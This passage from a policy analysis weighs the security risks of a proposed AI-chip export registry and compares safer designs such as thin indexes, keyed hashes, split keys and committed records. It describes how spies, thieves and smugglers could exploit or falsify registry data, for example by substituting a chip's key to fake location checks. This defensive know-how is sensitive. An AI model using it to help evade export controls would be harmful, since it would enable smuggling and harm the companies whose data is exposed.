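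A thief might even learn something from the chips the registry left out. If intelligence agencies' chips were exempt and serial numbers ran in sequence, gaps in the sequence could show roughly how many chips the agencies had bought and when. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would make this hard. It excludes all chips in the United States, so most gaps would come from ordinary American purchases.

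### Which fields each attacker would use

| Attacker | Most useful fields | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | Beneficial owners, remote customers, firmware versions | Choosing people to recruit and networks to hack |
| Military planner | Address, number of chips, linked sites, customers | Ranking targets and finding their backups |
| Thief | Status, intended location, arrival date | Finding servers in warehouses or on lorries |
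| Commercial rival | Chip models and ages, capacity sold, customers | Winning customers and undercutting prices |
| Smuggler | Open alerts, inspection plans, date and method of last check | Avoiding BIS |
| Corrupt insider | Whatever the job gives access to | Selling data to any of the others, or changing it |

An intelligence service would probably get the most from the database. A hacker could use a site's firmware versions to work out which known flaws might still be exploitable there. Ownership records would contain names, passport numbers and business ties, which could help a spy decide whom to approach. If the registry showed that Mr Lin secretly controlled Kenari, a spy could also threaten to expose him.

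Data centres have guards and cameras, so thieves would do better to target servers in transit. The registry would show which servers, worth roughly $400,000 each, buyers had not yet installed. If companies also had to report transfers a day in advance, as Canada requires for radioactive sources, a thief with access to the database would know where to intercept a shipment.

Rivals would mostly want the customer list. Registry entries on older chips could also be useful, because a company with thousands of ageing A100s will soon want to replace them. A reputable cloud company would probably not hack a government database, but a less careful one might buy the stolen data, or a foreign government might pass it to a favoured firm.

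Smugglers would care less about the map than about what BIS had noticed. They could pick out chips whose last location check was old or consisted only of a form. Inspection plans would be even more useful. If an inspector plans to check 59 servers at random at a large site where 5 percent are missing, on average only about three of the 59 will be missing. A smuggler who saw the list beforehand could bring back those few, or replace them with good fakes, and pass the inspection.

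A corrupt insider could get the data without breaking in. BIS analysts, contractors and perhaps private auditors would need access to do their jobs, and a bribed analyst's searches might look like ordinary work. Seniority doesn't guarantee honesty, since one of the alleged conspirators in the Super Micro case sat on the company's board.

### What attackers can already find out

The war with Iran has shown that a military can find data centres without a chip registry. In early March 2026, drones hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the US-Israeli attack on Iran, according to *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). By August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region, according to a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become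 sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards had published a list of 29 technology targets, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Iran seems to have chosen its targets largely by who owned them. After striking an Amazon site in Bahrain again in July, it said that Amazon provided cloud services for US military intelligence. Amazon's Pentagon contracts and its presence in Bahrain are both public. Satellite images showed extensive damage to the site, so Iran could probably confirm the damage without a spy there.

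Large AI sites are hard to hide even without a registry, because they use thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Planning permits often give a building's size and electricity supply, and companies often announce big projects. An outsider can use this information to make a fair estimate of capacity. For example, a 60-megawatt site could run at most about 48,000 H100s, and somewhat fewer if some of that power goes to cooling. The outsider still wouldn't know whether the building was full, what model the chips were or who was renting them.

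| Information | Usually public? | What a breach would add |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a large site | Yes, from permits, announcements and satellite images | Very little |
| Location of a small company's servers | Rarely | Building and operator |
| Capacity | Roughly, from the power supply | Number and model of chips actually installed |
| Ownership | Often the company, seldom the people behind it | Parent companies and beneficial owners |
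| Customers | Only when someone announces a deal | A full list, with each customer's share |
| Activity | Seldom | When chips arrived, started work or went silent |

A breach would therefore reveal the least new information about large sites' addresses, which a missile crew needs most. It would reveal more about tenants such as Kenari, whose 100 servers would be invisible from above in a building shared with dozens of other companies. Few governments would fire a missile at those servers, but a thief, a rival or an intelligence service might be very interested in them.

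Customer records could still change which large sites a military chose to target. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres "don't carry a sticker" saying they hold military data. A registry of remote customers could reveal which sites do if it included government users. This is a good reason to leave military customers out, although a blank customer field might reveal them anyway.

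An attacker could also use the registry to find backup sites. Cloud companies spread their services over separate groups of buildings, called availability zones, so that one can take over when another fails. In Bahrain, the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what the services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A registry field for linked data centres would help an attacker do the same elsewhere by showing which sites to hit together, although Iran damaged several zones in Bahrain without such a list.

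The danger also depends on which countries the registry covers. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) counts nearly 3,000 American data centres planned or under construction in late 2025, and describes data centres as attractive targets for hackers backed by Iran, China and Russia. A registry that excluded those American sites would mostly map chips in allied and neutral countries, so much of the risk would fall on companies and governments that had no vote on creating it.

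### Stolen data

Data theft is the harm with the most precedents and is usually the hardest to undo. A company can change a stolen password within minutes, but moving 6,000 servers to a new building is expensive. Some of the data would go out of date as owners resold chips and customers changed. A copy stolen in 2027 might not show who was renting chips in 2030, but it would probably still show where most of the buildings were.

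The OPM case shows how long it can take an agency to learn what it has lost. In July 2015 OPM said the stolen records included about 1.1 million people's fingerprints. In September it raised the figure to 5.6 million because officials had found archived records that nobody had analysed before, according to *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (Schumach, 2015). A chip registry would also accumulate archives, because BIS would want past owners and locations for its investigations, and the longer BIS kept those records, the more data a thief could take.

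A closer precedent is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used to collect information from plants with dangerous chemicals. Like a chip registry, it recorded where valuable targets were and what was inside. Companies reported their addresses, the quantities of chemicals they held and how they stored the chemicals. High-risk plants also described their alarms, barriers and vulnerabilities, and submitted the names and birth dates of people to be checked for terrorist ties.

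An intruder got into a device connected to the system between 23 and 26 January 2024, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. The intruder installed a web shell, a program for running commands on someone else's machine, and used it several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data or got beyond the device. This finding is fairly reassuring because CISA had encrypted everything in the system and kept the keys out of reach of that kind of access.

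CISA still had to warn every participant, because so many people's data had been at risk. It had never collected addresses for the people the plants had submitted for terrorism checks, so it asked the plants to warn them. A chip registry that held little personal data would also have trouble contacting people after a breach, but that seems acceptable because there would be less data to steal.

Hackers have already broken into BIS. On 13 July 2006, one of its most senior officials could not log in because someone had locked his account by trying it three times. Staff found three infected computers that day. In *Statement for the Record* (Jarrell, 2007), a Commerce Department security manager told Congress that staff had found 33 by 18 August, all but one of them BIS's. The computers had tried to contact 11 suspicious internet addresses. Investigators searched eight months of earlier firewall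 logs but could not establish when the break-in began.

BIS had no evidence that it had lost data, but one computer appeared to be preparing files for removal when staff isolated it. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that makers of encryption hardware had to send BIS detailed designs to get an export licence, though he stressed that he did not know whether the hackers were after them (*Bureau of Industry and Security Hacked*). The information exporters have to give BIS already made it a worthwhile target, and a chip registry would make it a more attractive one.

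These three breaches were chosen for their relevance, so they don't show how often attackers get into federal databases, and the BIS case is 20 years old. Both defences and attacks have improved since then. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

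Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. That suggests basic precautions still help a lot, although BIS would have less time to install a security update before someone tried to exploit the flaw. Basic precautions would not have been enough in 2006, when the attackers used flaws that had no fix yet, according to the Commerce Department.

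### Falsified records

An attacker who could change the registry might help smugglers more than one who only copied it. The simplest change would be to mark a working chip as destroyed, so that nobody expected it to reply to a ping. An attacker could also change the date of the last inspection, or attach a genuine licence number to a diverted H200 so that its presence in China looked lawful.

Changing a chip's key in the registry would be subtler. An attacker could make a new pair of keys, put the public key there and load the matching secret key onto an ordinary computer in Johor. That computer would then pass every ping as if it were the chip, which could be running in Shenzhen. The smuggler could skip the difficult part of cheating attestation, which is extracting the original secret key from the chip.

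BIS could catch many of these changes by comparing the registry with other organizations' records. Nvidia would still have the original public key, and a recycler would have no record of the chip it had supposedly destroyed. If a licence covered 1,000 chips and the registry linked 1,200 to it, BIS would know something was wrong. But analysts would have to make these comparisons. If they treated the registry as the master copy instead, they might "correct" a company's accurate report to match a false entry.

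An attacker could also make honest companies look guilty. A rival might delete Kenari's sales confirmations so that its servers seemed to be missing, which could delay its next order while BIS investigated. A smuggler might instead create false alarms to hide the alerts about its own missing chips. If someone altered the last reply date on 2 percent of a million chips, BIS would have 20,000 more alerts to clear. At two hours each, that would take about 20 people a full year.

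Even a suspicion of tampering would weaken the registry as evidence, and the damage could be lasting even if no entries had been altered. Suppose BIS discovered an intruder but, as in 2006, could not work out when the intruder had got in. A defendant who had filed a false report could argue that the intruder had changed it, and prosecutors would find it hard to say which entries were reliable.

Falsifying records is a more speculative harm than stealing them, because the official accounts of the OPM, CISA and BIS breaches are about data that intruders took or might have taken. An outsider would need to know how the system worked and which entries mattered, and would risk discovery with each change. Falsification would be much easier for a bribed employee who already had permission to edit records, so the most likely case is probably an employee changing a few records for a particular smuggler.

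### A registry that goes offline

An attack can stop an agency's work even if the intruder takes nothing, because the agency may have to shut down its systems. CISA took the chemical-security tool offline as soon as it noticed the intrusion. BIS turned off internet access in early September 2006 and had to replace hundreds of computers, according to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Hit Commerce Department*, although investigators had found only 33 infected ones. The following April, computers on the affected part of its network still had no internet access. If companies had been filing chip reports to those computers, they would have had to stop.

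The damage from an outage would depend on how much trade relied on the registry. If sellers had to look up each buyer before shipping, BIS would need a rule for outages. Halting all sales would anger the entire industry and give attackers an easy way to disrupt it, while letting sales continue unchecked would give smugglers an opening. The Super Micro defendants allegedly got at least $510 million of servers into China within weeks, so smugglers could divert a very large amount of hardware during even a short outage. A sensible compromise would be to let established customers keep buying and make new ones wait.

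An outage is usually easier to recover from than a data theft. When the system came back, BIS would see which chips had stopped replying during the outage and could ask companies for their overdue reports. With 125,000 server sales a year and three reports for each, a two-week outage would leave about 14,000 reports outstanding. Most would arrive quickly, but a smuggler could plausibly blame the outage for a late report.

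Losing the records for good would be much worse. InfoQ reports that Amazon told customers in 2026 it could not restore data they had kept only in Bahrain. A registry with a single copy could lose every chip's history to a missile, a fire or an extortionist who encrypted the files. Keeping several copies is an inexpensive way to protect against that, but each extra copy gives attackers another place to steal the data from, which is one argument for designs that split the data up.

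### Flaws in the chip

Some of the best-known security objections to chip tracking are mostly about location checks on the chips rather than a database. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, criticised the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act because it would have required every covered chip to have a location check. A hacker who found a flaw in that check might learn the locations of chips in sensitive government, military and business systems, and older chips might never get a fix. Manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so a flaw would also affect places where smuggling is not a problem.

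The group's most serious warning is that hackers could use the mechanism to disrupt or disable chips. The warning was partly a response to a clause that directed officials to study ways to alter how smuggled chips work, which could have led to a kill switch. The June 2026 text does not call for a kill switch. A location check that only signs a random number gives an attacker much less to exploit, although any badly written firmware can introduce a flaw.

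The group's historical example is the Clipper chip. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in its government-access feature that let users trick the chip into working without giving the government a usable way in. The group describes the flaw less exactly, as allowing unauthorised access. The case is a better warning about smugglers evading a location check than about hackers seizing control of chips.

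Hoefer warns of both kinds of risk. He says beacons or "call home" features would expose chips to spoofing and targeted attacks, and that tracking could end up broadcasting sensitive locations. Engineers would have to fix the first problem in the chip's hardware or firmware. The second also depends on who collects the replies and how long they keep them. A registry that relied only on sales reports and inspections would add no new flaw to any chip, but a thief could still steal its record of where the chips are. Making the chips secure would not prevent that if the database were poorly protected.

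A leak of the chips' public keys would do little harm, because an attacker can't use them to forge a chip's reply. The logs of the landmark servers that ping the chips would be more useful, because they would show the network address each chip replied from, and so where to begin an attack on its owner's systems.

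## Can a registry work without gathering all the data in one place?

A registry could leave most of its data with the companies that produce it, or encrypt the data so that nobody could read all of it at once. A thief who broke into BIS's systems would then get much less. But an investigator who can't see the whole list can't sort it by owner, building or date of last check to find suspicious patterns.

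### Four designs

In a full government database, BIS would hold every field. With a thin index, BIS would know which company holds each chip, and the companies would keep the details. With company-held records, BIS would have no list and would hear from companies only when the companies suspected diversion. An encrypted register would contain full records that no single organisation could unlock, and investigators could search it only in limited ways, such as looking up one serial number.

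| Design | What BIS could find alone | What one breach would expose | How a dishonest record-holder could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full government database | Any chip's history, and every chip at one address or under one owner | Everything | A company files false reports, or a BIS insider edits entries |
| Thin index | Who holds each chip, and which chips two companies claim or nobody does | Serial numbers and each company's total | Rewrite the details before BIS asks for them |
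| Company-held records | Almost nothing until a company reports or answers a demand | One company's records | Never report a problem |
| Encrypted register | Nothing without other organisations' help | Unreadable data, unless the thief also got enough of the key | File false records, or refuse BIS's searches |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the fullest kind of database, with each chip's serial number, ownership history, declared use and transfers. It also suggests connecting the database to customs agencies, cloud companies and chip sellers. Those connections would make the records easier to check but give attackers more ways in. The main advantage of a full database is that BIS could search it for things nobody had reported, such as every chip linked to a newly blacklisted company.

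A thin index might need only four fields: serial number, current holder, country and date of last update. BIS could still notice that a seller had transferred a server and no buyer had accepted it. It would have to ask every company involved to learn that two buyers had the same owner, or that ten small orders had gone to one building. A thief could still count the entries under each name and learn that Kenari Compute, the invented Malaysian company, had 800 chips, though not where they were or who rented them.

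American gun tracing suggests how company-held records might work. Federal law forbids a national register of gun owners, so the government's tracing centre searches paper records by hand. Kamara, Moataz and colleagues report in *A Decentralized and Encrypted National Gun Registry* that a trace takes four to seven business days on average and that only 65 percent of requests succeed. Chip companies should do better, since they can keep searchable electronic records. But BIS would still have to ask one company after another, and a guilty company would learn that BIS was interested in it.

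Leaving data with companies can still concentrate it. Nvidia's monitoring software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so a breach there could expose many customers at once. Yet no company has data on the whole market. Ansari rates cloud companies' hardware and billing records as usable for monitoring today, but notes that these records don't combine information from different providers.

### Who would hold the location data

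Supporters of the Chip Security Act have described it as a system in which companies keep the records. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that "the data stays with companies unless there's a problem to report." Companies would receive the location data, it says, and would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

That is a fair description of the reporting duty in the bill's 2025 versions, including an amendment the US House of Representatives (2025) published that August. But the Action Fund leaves out the clause that would let Commerce keep a central record of chips' locations and end users. The House bill already contained that clause when it was introduced, according to a summary by PRIA, a service that explains legislation.

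If Commerce used that power, the data would not stay with companies. The Action Fund also says agencies would get no real-time feed. That could still be true, because Commerce might update its record only twice a year. But even a six-month-old list of addresses would show fairly well where the world's exported AI chips are.

The June 2026 text from the US House of Representatives puts few limits on such a record. Commerce would have to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs enhanced chip security mechanisms, but that instruction doesn't mention the record. Commerce would also have to ask the public how companies and agencies should share information securely. It could use that consultation to choose a thin index or an encrypted register, since the bill doesn't require it to put everything in one database.

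The Action Fund has a better argument when it points out that chip operators already collect more revealing data than location, such as each GPU's power use. A location check would add little to what Kenari's own systems record about it. The added risk comes from storing Kenari's data in the same place as everyone else's.

### Collecting less and deleting it sooner

The simplest way to protect a field is not to collect it. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing and non-AI chips out of such schemes. BIS could also collect some fields in a less precise form.

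Exact location is the most obvious detail to leave out of the central record. The Action Fund says a ping can place a chip within about 50 miles, or 80 km. If the record gave only "within 80 km of Johor Bahru", BIS could rule out China, but a thief could not tell which building to visit. The operator would keep the exact address and release it if a check failed. However, BIS could not detect some moves on its own. For example, a server could move from Johor Bahru to Singapore, just across the water, without leaving the 80 km circle.

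Deleting records on a schedule limits how much history a thief can steal. BIS might delete routine ping results after 90 days and customer names after a year, but keep the chain of owners for as long as the chip works. A long investigation, such as the one into Megaspeed, could then lose its early customer records. Investigators should be able to stop the deletion of a company's records when they open a case, although that wouldn't save the records of companies nobody suspects yet.

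Governments and companies already use both of these methods for other kinds of data, and neither requires new technology.

### Why hashing the serial numbers fails

An attacker can still find the serial numbers in an index that stores only their hashes. Nobody can reverse a good hash function, but the attacker can hash every possible serial number and see which results appear in the index.

Hashing hides a value only if the value comes from a large enough random set, as Philippe, Glaser and Felten point out in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. If serial numbers had 13 digits, there would be 10 trillion possibilities. A high-end gaming GPU can calculate more than 10 billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in about 17 minutes. If an attacker knew the first five digits for a particular model, only 100 million possibilities would remain,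 and the search would take a hundredth of a second.

Adding a different secret random number to each entry before hashing it would stop the attack. But an investigator with a seized chip would know only its serial number, so they couldn't calculate the hash needed to find its entry.

A keyed hash solves this by mixing the same long secret key into every entry. Someone with the key can convert a serial number and look it up at once. A thief who steals only the index can't test guesses, because that requires the key, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. But all the protection now depends on the key, so a BIS employee who copied both it and the index could recover every serial number almost as quickly as with an unkeyed hash.

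### Splitting the key

BIS can reduce that danger by dividing the key among several organisations. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented, works like drawing a line on a graph.

Suppose the key is 7, and a line crosses the vertical axis at 7. Three organisations each get one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can together draw the line and find the 7. A single organisation can't, because lines through its point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a slightly different kind of arithmetic, but the idea is the same.

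If any two of three shares are enough to access the register, a thief has to break into two organisations, and the register still works if one organisation loses its share. Requiring all three would make theft harder, but one fire or one uncooperative partner could lock everyone out.

Election software already works this way. *MERGE* (2024) describes ElectionGuard, in which several "guardians" share the power to decrypt votes, and a set number of them can complete the decryption if the others are unavailable. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for collecting signatures in secret. It notes that a system with one administrator is easier to run, but that having several limits what any one of them can learn or do.

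The choice of organisations matters more than the mathematics, because any two that secretly cooperate can unlock all the data. For a gun registry, Kamara and colleagues suggest the National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union, on the theory that they would never conspire. For chips, Commerce's inspector general and an independent auditor might work.

### Checking a seized chip

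The gun registry is the closest existing model for an encrypted chip register. Kamara and colleagues designed it to meet the requirements of a bill that Senator Ron Wyden's office was drafting, and built a prototype. An encrypted directory links each gun's serial number to a county, and two custodians each hold half the key to the directory. The county's official holds the key to the full record. A chip version could replace the counties with record offices, perhaps one in each country, run by its trade ministry.

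Suppose customs officers in Singapore seize a server on its way to Hong Kong, and a BIS investigator reads the serial number stored in one of its chips. The search would go roughly as follows:

1. Her computer splits the number into two random-looking pieces. If the number were 4817, they might be 9260 and 5557, which add up to 14817. Dropping the first digit gives 4817.
2. She sends one piece to each custodian.
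3. The custodians' computers carry out a joint calculation on the pieces and the two halves of the key. Neither custodian sees the serial number or the whole key. The result is a search token that works only for this chip.
4. The directory's server uses the token to find one encrypted entry and sends it to her. The custodians send her what she needs to unlock that entry, which says "Malaysia".
5. Her computer and the Malaysian record office's carry out a similar calculation, and she receives the chip's record. Kenari owns it, its declared location is Johor, it passed a location check on 2 December, and nobody has reported a sale.

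She now has good reason to question Kenari, and she has seen nothing about its other 799 chips.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | This chip's record | Every other record |
| Each custodian | That she made a search | The serial number and the answer |
| Directory server | That she made a search, and possibly whether it repeats an earlier one | The serial number and the answer |
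| Malaysian record office | That BIS searched its records, and how many matched | Which chip or company BIS was asking about |

The record office can't see which chip she is asking about, so a corrupt official there couldn't warn Kenari. This is an advantage over company-held records, which BIS would have to request from Kenari directly.

Speed should not be a problem. In tests with 400 million records, many more than a chip register would need, the prototype found the right county in 0.3 seconds and retrieved 100 matching records in a minute or less. Adding 10,000 records took 45 minutes. At that rate, the records for the first million chips would take about 75 hours to load.

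The security is harder to judge. The proof assumes everyone follows the procedure, though some may try to learn more than they should. It doesn't cover a custodian who deliberately breaks the rules.

### What an encrypted register gives up

BIS would lose most of its ability to browse. The gun design allows searches on several fields at once, so an investigator could look for Mr Lin's name in each country's records, but she would have to think of him first. With a full database, she might discover that one person she had never heard of was behind 12 new companies.

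The limits that stop misuse would also slow large investigations. The draft gun bill would prohibit overly broad searches, and the server or the local official can enforce a similar rule by capping the number of records retrieved each day. With a cap of 100 chips a day, a dishonest investigator would need 27 years to copy a million records. But Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, so retrieving its records for a legitimate investigation would take nearly four years. BIS would need a way to raise the cap for a particular case, probably with the custodians' approval.

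Local control is another problem. Under the gun proposal, county officials decide which searches to allow and can take their data offline entirely, according to Brown University's *Brown researchers explore possibilities for an ultra-secure gun registry* (2021). That may reassure gun owners, but in a chip registry it would let Malaysia cut BIS off during a trade dispute. The gun design also gives shares of each county's key to three backups so that searches still work when the official is offline. BIS could insist on backups outside Malaysia, but the Malaysian government might then see little benefit in holding the records itself.

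### Private matching and access logs

Sometimes a registry user needs only a yes or no answer. A dealer who is offered a used server might want to know whether its chips are on BIS's list of missing chips, and BIS might not want to publish the list. *The Circle Game* (2016) describes a system like this for checking software against a list of known malware. A protected area of the system's processor does the lookup and returns only a yes or no, so the system's operator can't read the question, though the operator can still count how many questions each user asks.

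Private matching is already in everyday use. Google's Chrome browser can check whether a password has leaked without revealing the password to Google. A similar service could let buyers check whether BIS had listed a chip as missing, but smugglers could use it to find out whether BIS had noticed that a server was gone. BIS could limit the service to registered buyers checking chips that a seller had offered them, but some smugglers would be registered buyers.

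Access logs would help BIS catch that kind of abuse. A log would record who searched, when and under which case number, and a separate office should keep it so that a corrupt analyst couldn't edit it. Logs are routine in sensitive databases and would hardly hinder enforcement. But they work only if someone reads them, and a bribed analyst who looked up three chips a week might never stand out. The log would also need protection, since it would show whom BIS was investigating.

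### Commitments that expose later changes

A thin index leaves the details with companies, so Kenari could rewrite its records when it heard that BIS was coming. A commitment to the original records, published beforehand, would expose the change. Philippe and colleagues developed a version of this method for North Korea, which could commit to a full list of its nuclear sites without immediately giving the United States a list of targets.

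For chips, Kenari would hash each entry together with a secret random number, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until only one hash remained. It would publish that final hash every month. If BIS later asked about one chip, Kenari would reveal that chip's entry, its random number and about 10 intermediate hashes. BIS could recalculate the final hash and confirm that the entry had not changed, without seeing the other 799 entries. For a million chips, Kenari would supply only about 20 intermediate hashes.

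If each month's hash also covered the previous month's hash, Kenari couldn't change its past records without BIS noticing. Web browsers rely on similar structures to check public logs of website certificates, so the method is well tested, though not for chips.

As with hashed logs, the entry may have been false from the start, so someone still has to inspect some of the chips. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests using a public random number generator to choose which missile silos a country must show to be empty. BIS could choose servers the same way after each commitment, so neither Kenari nor a bribed official could influence the selection. Inspectors would have to arrive soon after the draw, because Kenari would see the result too.

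More advanced methods would let a company prove a fact about its records without revealing any of them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would let a country show that it was obeying a treaty's limits while keeping the details secret. A cloud company might similarly prove that its Chinese customers together had fewer than 760 H100s, without naming them. BIS would then know that the company's records complied with the November 2026 rule, but it would have no names to investigate if it suspected that some customers were fronts.

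### A workable combination

A thin index with committed company records looks like the best starting point. BIS could match sales with purchases, find the right company to question, and detect later changes to company records. Customers' names and owners' passport numbers would stay out of the central file. The index would be weakest against shell companies, because BIS couldn't see who was behind them. Adding each buyer's ultimate parent as a fifth field would help, but it would make the list more revealing if someone stole it.

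An encrypted register would protect the data better, but BIS would depend on custodians and foreign record offices that don't exist yet. Nobody has tried one on AI chips, and the gun registry is only a prototype. BIS could test the idea on a small scale by encrypting just the list of missing chips and letting a few large resellers check used servers against it.
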